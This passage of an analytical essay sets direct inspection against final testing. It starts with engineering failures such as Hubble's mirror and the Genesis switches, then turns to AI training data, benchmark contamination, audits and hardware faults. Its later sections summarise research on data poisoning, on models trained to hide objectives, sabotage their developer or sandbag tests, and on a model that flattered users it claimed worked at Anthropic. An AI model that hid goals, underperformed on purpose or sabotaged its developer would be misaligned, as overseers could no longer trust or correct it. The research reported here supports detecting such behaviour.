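This breaks the condition that a harmful defect must change the test's result, and better functional tests would not have solved the problem. An inspector with a ruler can find the fault at once, ideally before anyone closes the cabinet. Vogtle's ITAAC, its checklist for fuel loading, included cable separation.

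The NRC rated the finding as having low to moderate safety significance. In November 2021 it made two findings final and increased its oversight of the plant (NRC, 2021). The following year its inspectors found more cables too close together, on four valves, and judged the violation to be of very low significance.

### Falsified cable tests in South Korea

South Korean regulators learned from a tip-off that test reports for safety cables in nuclear reactors were false. In May 2013 they ordered two reactors, Shin Kori 2 and Shin Wolsong 1, to shut down. Shin Kori 1, already stopped for maintenance, had to stay off, and a fourth reactor could not get its operating licence until its owner had replaced the cables (Dalton, 2013, *South Korea Units Offline Over 'Falsified Test Reports'*).

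The cables controlled valves that cool the fuel or keep radioactive material from escaping in an emergency, according to an Associated Press story quoted by Bellona. They therefore had to keep working in the heat, steam and radiation of a serious accident, and a plant's only evidence that they would is a laboratory's report. *Counterfeit cables force shutdown of two South Korean nuclear power plants*, in Cabling Installation & Maintenance, cites an Associated Press report that the cables had failed 9 of 12 tests of how they would operate after a loss of coolant.

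The reactors had been running normally because the cables had never been exposed to those conditions. Twenty years of uninterrupted operation would give an engineer about 175,000 hours of clean results, none of them relevant to an accident. Tests have to cover the conditions of service, and for this equipment the most important are those of an accident.

Normal operation would never have exposed the forgery either. If a supplier lies about how much water a pump delivers, the plant's operators will probably discover it when they switch the pump on, but a lie about how a cable behaves in an accident can be discovered only through an accident, a repeated laboratory test or an informer. Buyers therefore have the strongest reason to repeat a test themselves when no later test covers the same property.

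The forgery extended well beyond these cables. The Korea Institute of Nuclear Safety counted 2,114 falsified test reports, 247 of them for replacement parts at 23 reactors (cited in WISE International, 2017). By October 2013, prosecutors had indicted about 100 people.

That month the plants' owner reported that control cables installed in Shin Kori 3 and 4, two reactors under construction, had failed flame and loss-of-coolant tests. World Nuclear News' *Recabling delays Shin Kori start ups* put the likely delay at another year. The three reactors that had been shut down in May got permission to restart in January 2014, after the owner had replaced their cables. A laboratory could have tested a few metres of the cable before any of it was installed.

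### Vessels that nobody will be able to reach at Hanford

At Hanford in Washington State, the US Department of Energy has been building a plant to turn liquid waste from nuclear weapons production into glass. Some of its tanks and pipes stand in *black cells*, sealed concrete rooms that will be too radioactive to enter once the plant is running. If a weld in one of these rooms starts to corrode, nobody will be able to inspect it, and repair may be impossible.

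The vessels and pipes in a black cell have to last for the plant's whole working life. A new tank with a thin weld or the wrong grade of steel may still pass a leak test. The crew can make repairs only until it seals the room. After that, the builder's records have to serve as evidence that the equipment will last.

After receiving allegations about quality, the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General examined those records in *The Department of Energy's $12.2 Billion Waste Treatment and Immobilization Plant* (2012) and substantiated the allegations. The department had bought and installed vessels that did not always meet quality or contract requirements. For some of the vessels the auditors reviewed, quality records were missing or not traceable to a particular part of the vessel, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DOE IG Issues Final Report on WTP Black Cell Vessel Quality Concerns*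 (2014).

An X-ray that can't be traced to a particular weld is nearly as bad as no record, because even if the weld it shows is perfect, an inspector can't tell whether that weld is on the tank in question. On an ordinary tank, the inspector could X-ray the weld again.

A missing record does not mean a bad weld, and the audit did not establish that any of the vessels would leak. But the plant's owner would have to decide whether to seal the room without knowing whether the welds were sound. Cascade PBS's *New doubts about Hanford tanks' safety* (2012) reports that the department told the auditors it had put all further black cell installations on hold until independent reviewers had looked at key design work. The Department of Energy's *Independent Oversight Review, Waste Treatment and Immobilization Plant* (2013) later looked at piping, assessing how the contractor bought prefabricated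 pipe sections for the black cells and other hard-to-reach places. It makes sense to check the sections when they are bought, because inspectors can still reach every side of them before they are installed.

### The Hubble telescope's mirror

NASA launched the Hubble Space Telescope in April 1990 and found within two months that it could not focus properly. Its main mirror, 2.4 metres across, was too flat towards the edge. The telescope was supposed to gather 70% of a star's light into a circle with a radius of 0.1 arcseconds, but the circle containing that much light had a radius of 0.7 arcseconds.

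NASA's *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990) traces the fault in the telescope's mirror to the instrument that guided the polishing. Perkin-Elmer shaped the mirror by repeatedly measuring its surface and polishing away the errors. The measuring device, called a reflective null corrector, used two small mirrors and a lens to create an optical template of the correct shape. The distances between these parts had to be accurate to within 10 micrometres. The lens was 1.3 millimetres out of place, 130 times the tolerance.

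The mistake was an easy one to make. Workers set the position of the lens by bouncing light off the polished end of a metal rod, over which they had fitted a cap with a small hole. The cap had a coating to stop it reflecting, but a little of the coating had broken away beside the hole. The light apparently bounced off the cap instead of the rod, which put the lens in the wrong place. When the adjusting screws then ran out of travel, someone added spacers to move the lens further. (The investigators could not find the original records. They reconstructed these events from the surviving equipment.)

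Perkin-Elmer then polished the mirror until it matched the template better than the contract required, and used the same device for the acceptance test. Any error in the template passed into the glass, and the test was bound to show an excellent result anyway.

Two other instruments gave different results. The table gives their accuracy in wavelengths of red light. The mirror's actual error was about 0.4 wavelengths, ten times what the specification allowed.

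| Instrument | Accuracy | Result | Perkin-Elmer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective null corrector | Supposedly 0.01 | No significant error in the mirror | Accepted |
| Refractive null corrector, made only of lenses | 0.02 | Error in the mirror | Dismissed as less precise |
| Inverse null corrector, which imitates a perfect mirror | 0.14 | Error in the reflective null corrector | Blamed on the inverse null corrector |

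Even the crudest of these instruments could detect an error of 0.4. Perkin-Elmer's staff treated the reflective device as "certified" and the others as "uncertified", although the investigators found no document certifying any of them. The readings deeply worried some people in the division that made the mirror, but there is no sign that they formally raised their concerns outside the division. The company had also kept quality inspectors out of the area where its staff assembled the reflective device.

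A full optical test of the assembled telescope would have cost about as much as its optical assembly, partly because the test needed additional mirrors at least as large as the one being tested. NASA and Perkin-Elmer reasoned that only a test as accurate as the mirrors would be useful, and that they could not justify the cost. They were wrong to dismiss less accurate tests. Confirming that the mirror met its specification did require a very accurate test, but a much rougher and cheaper one could have detected an error ten times the limit.

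Engineers tested the assembled Hubble telescope through an opening about 0.3 metres wide, but only to see whether it focused in the right place. The NASA investigators thought that carefully analysing the data might have revealed the fault, even though the telescope was lying on its side and sagging under its own weight during the test. Eastman Kodak had also made a spare mirror, using different test equipment. The investigators had every reason to believe that its shape was correct, but nobody used the spare mirror or Kodak's equipment to check Perkin-Elmer's work.

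Under Weyuker's axiom, tests can be adequate for each part without being adequate for the whole, which is a general reason to keep a final test. A more mundane reason is that the test of a part may be wrong, as it was for Hubble's mirror. The late repair required a space shuttle mission in December 1993, when astronauts fitted corrective optics. The designers of those optics could examine the faulty test device, which had sat untouched since Perkin-Elmer finished the mirror.

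### The switches of the Genesis capsule

The Genesis spacecraft collected particles from the Sun and sent them back to Earth in a capsule. On 8 September 2004 the capsule's parachutes did not open, and it hit the Utah desert at 193 miles an hour.

The Genesis capsule's parachutes depended on small switches that sensed its deceleration in the atmosphere. The deceleration was meant to push a weight inside each switch against a spring. At three times the force of gravity, the weight would touch a contact and arm a timer. When the force fell below that level again, the contact would break and the timer would start, firing the first parachute 5.7 seconds later. NASA's *Genesis Mishap Investigation Board Report* explains that the design had the switches backwards, so the deceleration pushed each weight away from its contact.

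The capsule carried two electronic units, either of which could fire the parachutes. This protects against a broken unit, but both units followed the same faulty design, so all their switches faced the wrong way.

Lockheed Martin, which built the capsule, had planned to check the direction of the switches by spinning them in a centrifuge, but it dropped this test. Instead, an engineer compared the drawings with those of Stardust, an earlier capsule with the same kind of switch, and concluded that they matched. Stardust's builders had used a centrifuge. The engineer was trained in electronics and had little experience of mechanical drawings.

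Managers learned of the change from one line on a slide, which stated that the check had moved to the "unit test" and that no separate test was necessary. They assumed that the unit test would show which way the switches faced, but it showed only that current could pass through them, as it also can when a switch is mounted backwards. Nobody the investigators interviewed could remember any discussion of the line.

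All this seemed reasonable because people trusted the old design. NASA engineers call a reused design "heritage", and many people on the project believed that heritage equipment needed less scrutiny. But the designers had moved the switches to a different circuit card, partly to protect them from being set off by buffeting, so evidence from Stardust did not show that the changed design would work. The designers recognised that this was a break with the Stardust design, but according to a later NASA summary, news of the change did not spread effectively through the project. ASK Magazine (2013), a NASA publication on project management, includes a warning from an engineer who often hears that heritage equipment needs no testing, even though NASA rarely builds anything exactly the same way twice.

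Reviewers had several chances to notice the defect. The main design review of the electronic unit took four hours and covered 148 pages of slides. An outside team had three days for its June 2000 review, but its members did not examine the switches because they thought a heritage design was unlikely to have a fault.

A single run in the centrifuge would almost certainly have been enough, because a backwards switch fails every time. For a design error of this sort, the conditions of the test matter far more than the number of repetitions. (The investigators expected scientists to meet most of the mission's goals anyway, by recovering samples from the wreckage.)

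### Relying on one line of evidence

In each case people relied on a single kind of evidence that could not reveal its own error, and gathering more of it would not have helped. Perkin-Elmer could have measured the mirror another hundred times with the misassembled device, and Vogtle's staff could have started every pump daily for a year, without finding the problem. The engineer who misread the Genesis drawings would probably have misread them a second time.

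A fairly crude second check can still be useful if it fails for different reasons than the first. If the main check misses one serious fault in 100 and an independent one misses one in five, only one in 500 gets past both. Measuring with a ruler at Vogtle or testing a sample of cable in a Korean laboratory would have cost very little compared with the work being checked.

Hubble is a harder case because the second line of evidence existed and the people in charge dismissed it. They blamed the cruder instrument, which is usually at fault when it disagrees with a precise one. But they should have calculated whether its known inaccuracy was large enough to account for the difference, and it was not. A project can set a rule in advance that it will not accept a part until someone has explained every contradictory result with evidence.

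These cases are well known because they went wrong, so they don't show how often it is safe to replace an inspection with a later test, or a final test with checks on the parts. The practice is reckless if six of 20 projects that took similar shortcuts failed, but it could be a sensible way to save money if six of 20,000 did, and the six investigation reports would be the same in either case. Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they did at the time, as the Hubble board acknowledged about its own judgments.

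Estimating a failure rate requires counting the successes too. The ultrasonic testers on the Thresher did this on a small scale and found that 125 of the 145 untouched joints were sound.

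## Judging training data by testing the trained model

The shipyard could have tested every joint on the Thresher with enough ultrasonic teams. No developer could hire enough people to read all of a large language model's training data, which would take one person tens of thousands of years. AI developers therefore have to rely on testing the finished product more than shipbuilders did.

Developers also have a better reason than necessity for judging training data by testing the trained model. Users deal with the model and never see the data, so a false sentence does them no harm if it doesn't affect the model's behaviour. It is hard to predict what a model will learn from a document by reading it, and one wrong date among a thousand correct ones may make no difference. An evaluation measures the model's behaviour directly, and the developer has to run one anyway.

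This is a good argument for testing models, but it doesn't show that a good score means the data was sound. A developer would also want to know whether the data was sound before training the next model on it, or offering this one for uses the evaluation didn't cover.

### Equal scores from different models

The standard test in machine learning scores the model on *held-out* data, a random part of the dataset that the developer sets aside before training. The model can't have memorised the answers, but any defect present throughout the dataset is also in the test.

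*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) mentions a model for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The held-out pictures have the same marks, so a model that relies on them still scores well on the test. Someone looking through the pictures could have noticed the ink in a few minutes.

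They mainly study a problem that can arise even when the data has no such flaw. They call a training process *underspecified* if it could return many different models with about equally good held-out scores. Suppose a model has to estimate a furnace's temperature from two thermometers, *a* and *b*, which always gave the same reading while engineers were collecting the data. The rule *wa* + (1 − *w*)*b* is then exactly right for every value of *w*, so every version gets a perfect score. If *b* later sticks at 0 while the furnace is at 900 degrees, the model still estimates 900 if *w* = 1, but it estimates 450 if *w* = 0.5 and 0 if *w* = 0. Nothing in the training or the test favours one version over another, so *w* depends on accidents such as the random numbers used to start training.

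D'Amour and colleagues looked for this in working systems for recognising images, reading medical scans, processing language and making predictions from health records. They trained each system several times, changing only details of this kind. The held-out scores hardly changed, but in every application the copies differed on *stress tests*, which use specially designed inputs to probe a particular behaviour.

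So a pass is evidence about the model that passed, and a second model trained on identical data might fail. Reading the data wouldn't have helped here, because all the copies had the same data. The researchers' remedy is more testing, aimed explicitly at each behaviour the application needs. A tester can compare accuracy between groups of patients, blur the pictures, or change one detail of an input and see whether the answer changes when it shouldn't. (These were narrow systems by today's standards, and the experiments don't show how much large language models vary in the same way.)

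### Data problems that appeared in use

*Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 53 people working in India, the United States and four African countries who built AI for purposes such as cancer detection, landslide detection and suicide prevention. It uses the term *data cascade* for a data problem that compounds and causes harm downstream. Of the interviewees, 92% had experienced at least one, and 45% reported two or more in a single project.

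In one example, developers trained models to detect eye disease using very clean images, because clean images gave high scores. In use, specks of dust on the images made the models fail. A test on equally clean images would not have revealed this problem.

The interviewees said little in favour of judging data by the trained model's performance. Data cascades took a long time to appear, and teams had few good indicators of them. By the time one appeared, the team might have to do costly rework or abandon the project. Sambasivan and colleagues also cite earlier research that recommends validating data with purpose-built tools "instead of using model performance as a proxy for data quality".

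The 92% does not measure how often projects fail, though. The researchers found people partly through personal contacts and asked them about data problems, and someone who has worked in AI for five years will probably remember one. The interviews also can't show how many projects neglected their data without harm. They do show that many experienced developers had data problems that held-out scores did not reveal.

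### A few documents among millions

Attackers plant some of the bad data. Much training text comes from the public web, where they can publish documents meant to give a model a hidden behaviour. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would have to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to attack because they train on more text.

Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch (Souly, Rando et al., 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). About 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise a model at every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.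 In the largest models, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

Ordinary tests don't reveal the effect. Even many passes don't help, because they bound the failure rate only for inputs like those tested.

Reading a sample of the data is hardly better. If all the documents were as long as the planted ones, the largest dataset would hold about 155 million of them. A reader would need a random sample of nearly 1.9 million documents to have a 95% chance of including at least one planted document, and reading that sample would take about 18 years without a break. A program can scan everything in far less time, but someone first has to specify what it should look for. The remaining option is to control where the data comes from.

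None of this shows that attackers are poisoning models. *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), an opinion post by Semgrep, which sells security tools, said there was no public evidence of deliberate poisoning in widely used open models. Semgrep also thinks that nobody can reliably detect such tampering. If so, the lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data gradually weakened the effect of poisoning, so some attacks may fade before the model reaches users.

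### Test questions in the training data

A test also has to be independent of the thing it checks. If the training data contains the test's questions and answers, the model may reproduce memorized answers. AI researchers call this *contamination*. A contaminated score can't show that the data is good, because it partly reflects a fault in that data.

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the best-known test of a model's programming ability. It has 500 problems from public software projects. The model gets a description of a fault and a copy of the code, and its repair has to pass tests that the model can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) recommended that developers stop reporting scores on the benchmark.

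One clue was that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible because their hidden tests required things the descriptions never mentioned. In one task, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only". In its written reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from the release notes of a later version of the software.

To find out how extensive the problem was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original human repair or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Given only a task's identifying number, Google's model reproduced details of both the repair and the statement. GPT-5 had been given the answers, so OpenAI used another model to check that it hadn't revealed too much.

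OpenAI also audited 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently, with at least six software engineers reviewing each. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%), which means at least 16% of the whole set is flawed. Often the tests rejected working repairs that weren't written in one particular way. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10% on its page *SWE-bench Verified*, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

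Flawed tests lower the score by failing models that have done the work properly, and contamination raises it by letting models pass by remembering the answer, so nobody can work out the true figure from the score alone.

A benchmark is also a dataset, so someone has to inspect it. Three experts independently reviewed every problem in SWE-bench Verified before its release, but their review evidently wasn't enough. OpenAI recommended replacing it with SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder cases of contamination. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise*, estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken.

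The natural way to check for contamination is to search the training data. Test writers can put a *canary string*, a distinctive run of characters, in the test's files so that developers can find and remove any data containing it. This works only if nobody has copied the questions elsewhere without the string. Writing new questions and keeping them private avoids the search but takes a lot of expert time.

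### Looking for a hidden objective

An *alignment audit* checks whether training has given a model some goal or habit that its developer doesn't know about, whereas ordinary evaluations test whether the model can do something. Researchers have begun to measure the detection probability of these audits properly, by planting a defect and seeing who finds it.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it. Four teams who didn't know the objective tried to discover it, some with access to the model's weights (its learned numbers) and training data and some without. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four succeeded.

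The experiment is too small to show how much it helps to see the data. Teams differ in skill and luck, and four teams are not enough to average that out. The teams that could see the data also had the weights, so it's unclear which was responsible when they succeeded. The teams also knew there was something to find.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* made the exercise repeatable by replacing the human teams with AI agents. Sheshadri and colleagues extended the approach to a more varied set of 56 models. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering its users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and further training had made it less likely to confess. Their agent questioned a model and then made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

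The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. Most of the tools that examined the model's internal workings helped little or not at all on average. The most helpful tool raised the success rate to 58.0%. It had a second model write varied openings, which the audited model then continued as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. A related tool made the audited model write the user's side of a conversation. This exposed one model that gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, because it invented users who claimed to work there.

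In effect, these tools got the models to produce something resembling their training data, which an auditor with access to the data could have read directly. For half of the models, the developers had instilled the behaviour with 6,000 conversations, 3,000 of which demonstrated it. Ten random conversations would include at least one demonstration 99.9% of the time. None of the 13 sets of tools in *AuditBench* searched the training data, so the benchmark doesn't compare the two approaches. Such a comparison would unfairly favour reading the data, because in a real dataset the relevant text might be one document in a million.

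The agent's success also depended on how the developers had trained the model. Across all the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than about two percentage points. Nobody knows which group a future model with an accidental defect would resemble.

Every model in *AuditBench* had something wrong with it, so the benchmark can't measure how often auditors would accuse a harmless model. Real auditors need to know this too, and two other experiments included harmless models.

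- Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, had a person and an automated agent audit five models at Anthropic. They identified all three that had learned to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the harmless ones. The saboteurs had no training in concealment, and three catches out of three are consistent with a miss rate of up to 63%.
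- Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, studied models that deliberately do worse on a test than they could. The testers first classified one model out of five correctly. They missed one that was underperforming and accused all three harmless ones. After they were allowed to train the models, they got two right.

Taylor and colleagues found that training on a single correct example restored every underperforming model to its full ability. This training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so it was better at restoring ability than at identifying which models were underperforming. Their results may be too pessimistic about detecting accidental defects, since one team had built the models to fool the other. Together, the two experiments suggest that model audits are decent at catching unhidden defects but poor when someone has worked to hide them.

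### Data that looks harmless

So far, inspecting the data would often have been the better check, at least when someone knew what to look for. But testing the trained model can detect subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, where inspecting the data fails.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original subliminal learning set-up. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it is obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers, such as 845, 778, 982. They discard any output that mentions the obsession and train a "student" model on the remaining numbers. The student sometimes says a cat when asked for its favourite animal.

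An inspector could read every one of those sequences and find nothing wrong, but asking the student about animals reveals the change immediately. The same happens with ordinary prose. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), the training texts were faithful paraphrases. The student's preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the texts were unrelated to the teacher's preference for them, and by 18.1 points when the texts contradicted that preference.

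The tester has to think to ask about the trait. The researchers knew which animal to ask about because they had chosen it. A developer who doesn't know the teacher's trait has, like the auditing agent, a very large number of possible questions to choose from.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests recording which model produced the data and testing that model for bad traits. This is like testing the welder as well as the weld, and it seems right when inspecting the data reveals nothing. It also covers the known danger fairly well, because the evidence that traits pass from teacher to student through such data comes mainly from pairs that started as the same model, and results for different models are mixed.

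Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a training method that saves compute by leaving the original model unchanged and adjusting a small set of added numbers. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found subliminal transfer in all eight training tasks it tested, after filtering the data with both fixed rules and GPT-4.1 as a judge. The effect is therefore unlikely to be limited to number sequences, but results from eight tasks don't settle whether it depends on LoRA.

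Once a test has revealed a trait, the developer still has to find the data responsible. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tried to trace it mathematically. Their best method gives each piece of training text *z* a score of roughly

∇*L*(*z*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*q*),

where *q* is an example of the unwanted behaviour and *L* is the model's error. The two gradients, ∇*L*, show which way learning from *z* and learning from *q* would push the model's parameters. If the pushes point the same way, the score is high, and *z* is a suspect. The matrix *H*⁻¹ adjusts for how sensitive the error is to changes in different directions.

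This worked well for one model and a preference for dogs, where the highest-scoring 10% of tokens were enough to produce the whole effect. It worked less well for the same model and a preference for elephants. Scoring entire number sequences, which are closer to what a developer would want to delete, barely worked on another model except for the preference for dogs. Weckbecker and colleagues found no consistent explanation for these differences.

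Comparing outputs from several teachers with different preferences usually located the responsible tokens better, but someone investigating a suspicious dataset rarely has access to the other teachers. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* claims that its method identifies and prevents the transfer without harming task performance. The paper dates from October 2026, so other groups have had little time to check the method.

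A developer who discovers such a trait may therefore have to discard everything the teacher produced. The loss is tolerable if that was one small dataset with a recorded source, but much greater if somebody has already mixed it into the rest, so developers have good reason to record where their data came from.

### Filtering before training

After developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, an evaluation will show it refusing them. Weckbecker and colleagues summarise research showing that this kind of training suppresses a behaviour without removing the ability behind it, and that a little further training can bring the behaviour back.

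That matters most when a company publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then train the model further. Even an accurate evaluation of the released model doesn't cover the versions they produce.

If the dangerous material was never in the training data, the model has no suppressed ability to recover. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering data before training gives open models safeguards that resist tampering, and Weckbecker and colleagues count filtering among the few measures that demonstrably do so. No test of the finished model can replace this direct check of the data, because a model that refuses or answers badly today may still have the knowledge.

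Filtering, like all inspection by content, works for subjects with a recognisable vocabulary but can't remove a trait hidden in strings of numbers. Deleting whole documents may also discard much harmless text along with a few bad lines, so some researchers prefer to mask individual tokens.

### Letting outsiders search the data

Outside evaluators usually have to test the model because the developer won't show them the data, which may contain private information or trade secrets. EleutherAI, a research group, and OpenMined, which makes privacy software, tried a way for evaluators to search the data without seeing it. The evaluator writes a search program and tries it on made-up data with the same structure. The developer reads the code, runs it on the real data and returns a summary of the results.

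They demonstrated it on more than 200,000 documents, including some from a special set with many mentions of three common biological agents, which were fairly harmless stand-ins for more dangerous ones. Since the organisers knew which documents mattered, they could measure how well a simple keyword search did.

| Search term | Share of relevant documents found | Share of flagged documents that were relevant |
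|---|---|---|
| subtilis (a soil bacterium) | 79% | 79% |
| RSV (a respiratory virus) | 60% | 11% |
| influenza | 57% | 21% |

Finding 57% of the documents is plenty for showing that the data contains a subject, but it is a poor result if the aim is to remove them, especially since EleutherAI notes that large models can learn from just a few loosely related documents. If the dataset were truly private, the evaluator also wouldn't know the figures in the table.

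The evaluator has to trust that the developer ran the program as written, on the actual training data. EleutherAI lists verifying this as future work. Until it can be verified, a dishonest developer could pass by running the program on a cleaner dataset, whereas testing the public model at least examines the model people use.

### Legal duties to check the data

European law does not let developers of high-risk AI systems rely on the finished system's test results alone. The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the amended text of Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, which requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. Developers must also manage the sourcing, labelling and cleaning of the data, and examine it for gaps and harmful biases.

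If a high-risk system involves no training, these duties still apply to its testing data, which is sensible given what happened to SWE-bench Verified.

The duties are not yet in force. An amending law of July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). How strict they are will depend a good deal on the meaning of "to the best extent possible". A hospital supplier with 20,000 labelled scans can have somebody look at all of them, but a company with trillions of words can argue, with some justification, that automatic filters and a record of sources are the best anyone can do.

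Aviation is moving the same way. Under the rules for aircraft software, a developer can verify a compiler's output without first establishing that the compiler is dependable. For systems that learn from data, the framework of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) includes both tests of the system, including its robustness, and controls on how developers collect, select and label the data, with checks that the data is representative. EASA calls this part of the work *learning assurance*, and its guidance has a separate section on data management.

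EASA is turning this guidance into regulation. Its plan for the new rules, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, bases them on *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* and links them to the chapter of the AI Act that contains Article 10. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the first proposal covers AI that assists people or works alongside them, and that a second, planned for 2026, would adapt the general framework to particular parts of aviation.

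## Judging a training run by testing the finished model

Good data doesn't guarantee a good model. During a training run, the reward may favour the wrong behaviour, a program may contain a bug, a chip may miscalculate, or somebody may leave a setting different from the plan. A developer can check for each of these directly:

| What can go wrong | A direct check |
|---|---|
| The reward favours the wrong behaviour | See how the reward scores a sample of good and bad answers |
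| A program has a bug | Give it inputs whose correct outputs are known |
| A chip miscalculates | Repeat part of the calculation on another chip and compare |
| A setting differs from the plan | Compare the plan with the run's records, including what each program actually received |

The alternative is to let the run finish and judge it by evaluating the model, which can also catch faults that nobody thought of.

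### Chips that miscalculate

A chip with *silent data corruption* returns a wrong number without reporting an error. This is rare, but training a large model can take thousands of chips running for months. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites Meta's count of six interruptions caused by silent data corruption in 54 days of training Llama 3, and Google's estimate of one event every week or two while training Gemini.

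They obtained 15 servers that had failed a cloud company's tests for such errors, paired each with a healthy server, and trained the same model on both. The software made any two healthy servers produce exactly the same numbers, so any difference within a pair came from the faulty hardware.

The faults made the models' parameters drift steadily away from those of the healthy copies. In the worst case, the error in one training step was 5.1% as large as the correct gradient. But the training loss, the measure of error that developers watch during a run, was nearly identical on every server.

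The drift may not matter much. Ma and colleagues also used the servers to train an existing model further on multiple-choice questions. On one set, CosmosQA, the healthy server's model answered 90.8% correctly, and most of the faulty servers' models came within about a percentage point of that. They gave some different answers, but no more than shuffling the training examples produced (6.7%). A developer who accepts the variation from shuffling therefore has little reason to object to these faults.

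One server produced a model that got every CosmosQA question wrong. The model's loss had spiked near the end of training, too late for it to recover. The loss spiked earlier on two other servers, and those models recovered during the rest of training. The first server produced normal models on two other sets of questions, so a good result from one run doesn't show that the hardware is sound.

Any evaluation would reveal a model that gets everything wrong. Subtler faults are harder to judge, because the experiments used one server at a time and were much shorter than a full-scale run. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that longer training or a larger model might reveal more harm.

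Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, planted faults in smaller models by flipping single bits during calculations. For most bit positions the loss on test data stayed close to normal, although the parameters changed in every run. The damaging flips were in the exponent, the part of a stored number that sets its size. (They triggered faults much more often than real chips do, so the experiment shows what faults can do and not how often they do it.)

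The direct check is to do the calculation twice. Ma and colleagues first tried adding checksums to matrix multiplications, which takes less computation, but the checksums did not detect the faults reliably. Altenbernd and colleagues think this suggests the faults lay outside the multiplication circuits. Ma's team suggests keeping a spare group of chips that repeats the work of a different group at each step. With 100 groups, this would add about 1% to the hardware and check each group once every 100 steps. That would catch a persistent fault quickly but could miss a temporary one.

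*TrainSDC* (2026) tested a check that looks for signs of corruption at each step and repeats a suspicious step before updating the model. The check raised one false alarm in 1,628 clean steps. It caught 71% of planted faults in one small model and 63% in another. It caught 82% of faults that corrupted 100,000 numbers, compared with 42% of those that corrupted ten. The check misses about a third of faults, but it can still be worth using because repeating a step after a false alarm takes very little computation.

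Checking a training run too often can keep a fault from showing up. When Ma and colleagues compared one server with its healthy partner once per step, they found errors at every step. When they compared the two after each part of the calculation, errors were very infrequent, probably because stopping to compare left the chips less busy. Testing hardware before the run isn't enough either, because some of the 15 servers in the study passed their tests at first and started to fail only after being used for training.

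### Faults hidden by a capable model

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the systems that run its Claude models for users. The faults arose after training, but they show how a capable model can mask a fault in the systems it runs on.

The first began on 5 August 2025, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs and got worse answers. At first it affected about 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how the system distributed requests sent many more of them to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16%. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, in this period had at least one message misrouted. Some were affected much more than others because the system tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same server.

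Anthropic admits that its evaluations did not capture the problem, partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes". The evaluations were also noisy. Suppose an evaluation has 500 questions, the model normally gets 80% right, and misrouting lowers its chance of answering correctly by ten percentage points. If 0.8% of the questions are misrouted, the expected score falls by 0.08 points. If 16% are misrouted, it falls by 1.6 points, which is less than the 1.8 points that such a score typically varies by chance.

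The system has the length of each request and the type of server that handled it, so a program could have compared the two directly and flagged the first mismatch without using any test questions.

The second fault, a wrong setting on some servers, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third traced back to December 2024, when engineers noticed that the system sometimes dropped the most probable next token, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they believed they had found the cause, so they fixed it and removed the workaround. This exposed another bug, in the compiler, that the workaround had been masking for months. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were switched on.

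Users began complaining in early August, but their reports were hard to distinguish from the usual complaints, and each fault caused different symptoms on different hardware. Anthropic did not start investigating until late August. It has since made its evaluations more sensitive and decided to run them continuously on the systems that serve users. It also added a test for unexpected characters, which is close to a direct check because it targets one known fault rather than a drop in the average score.

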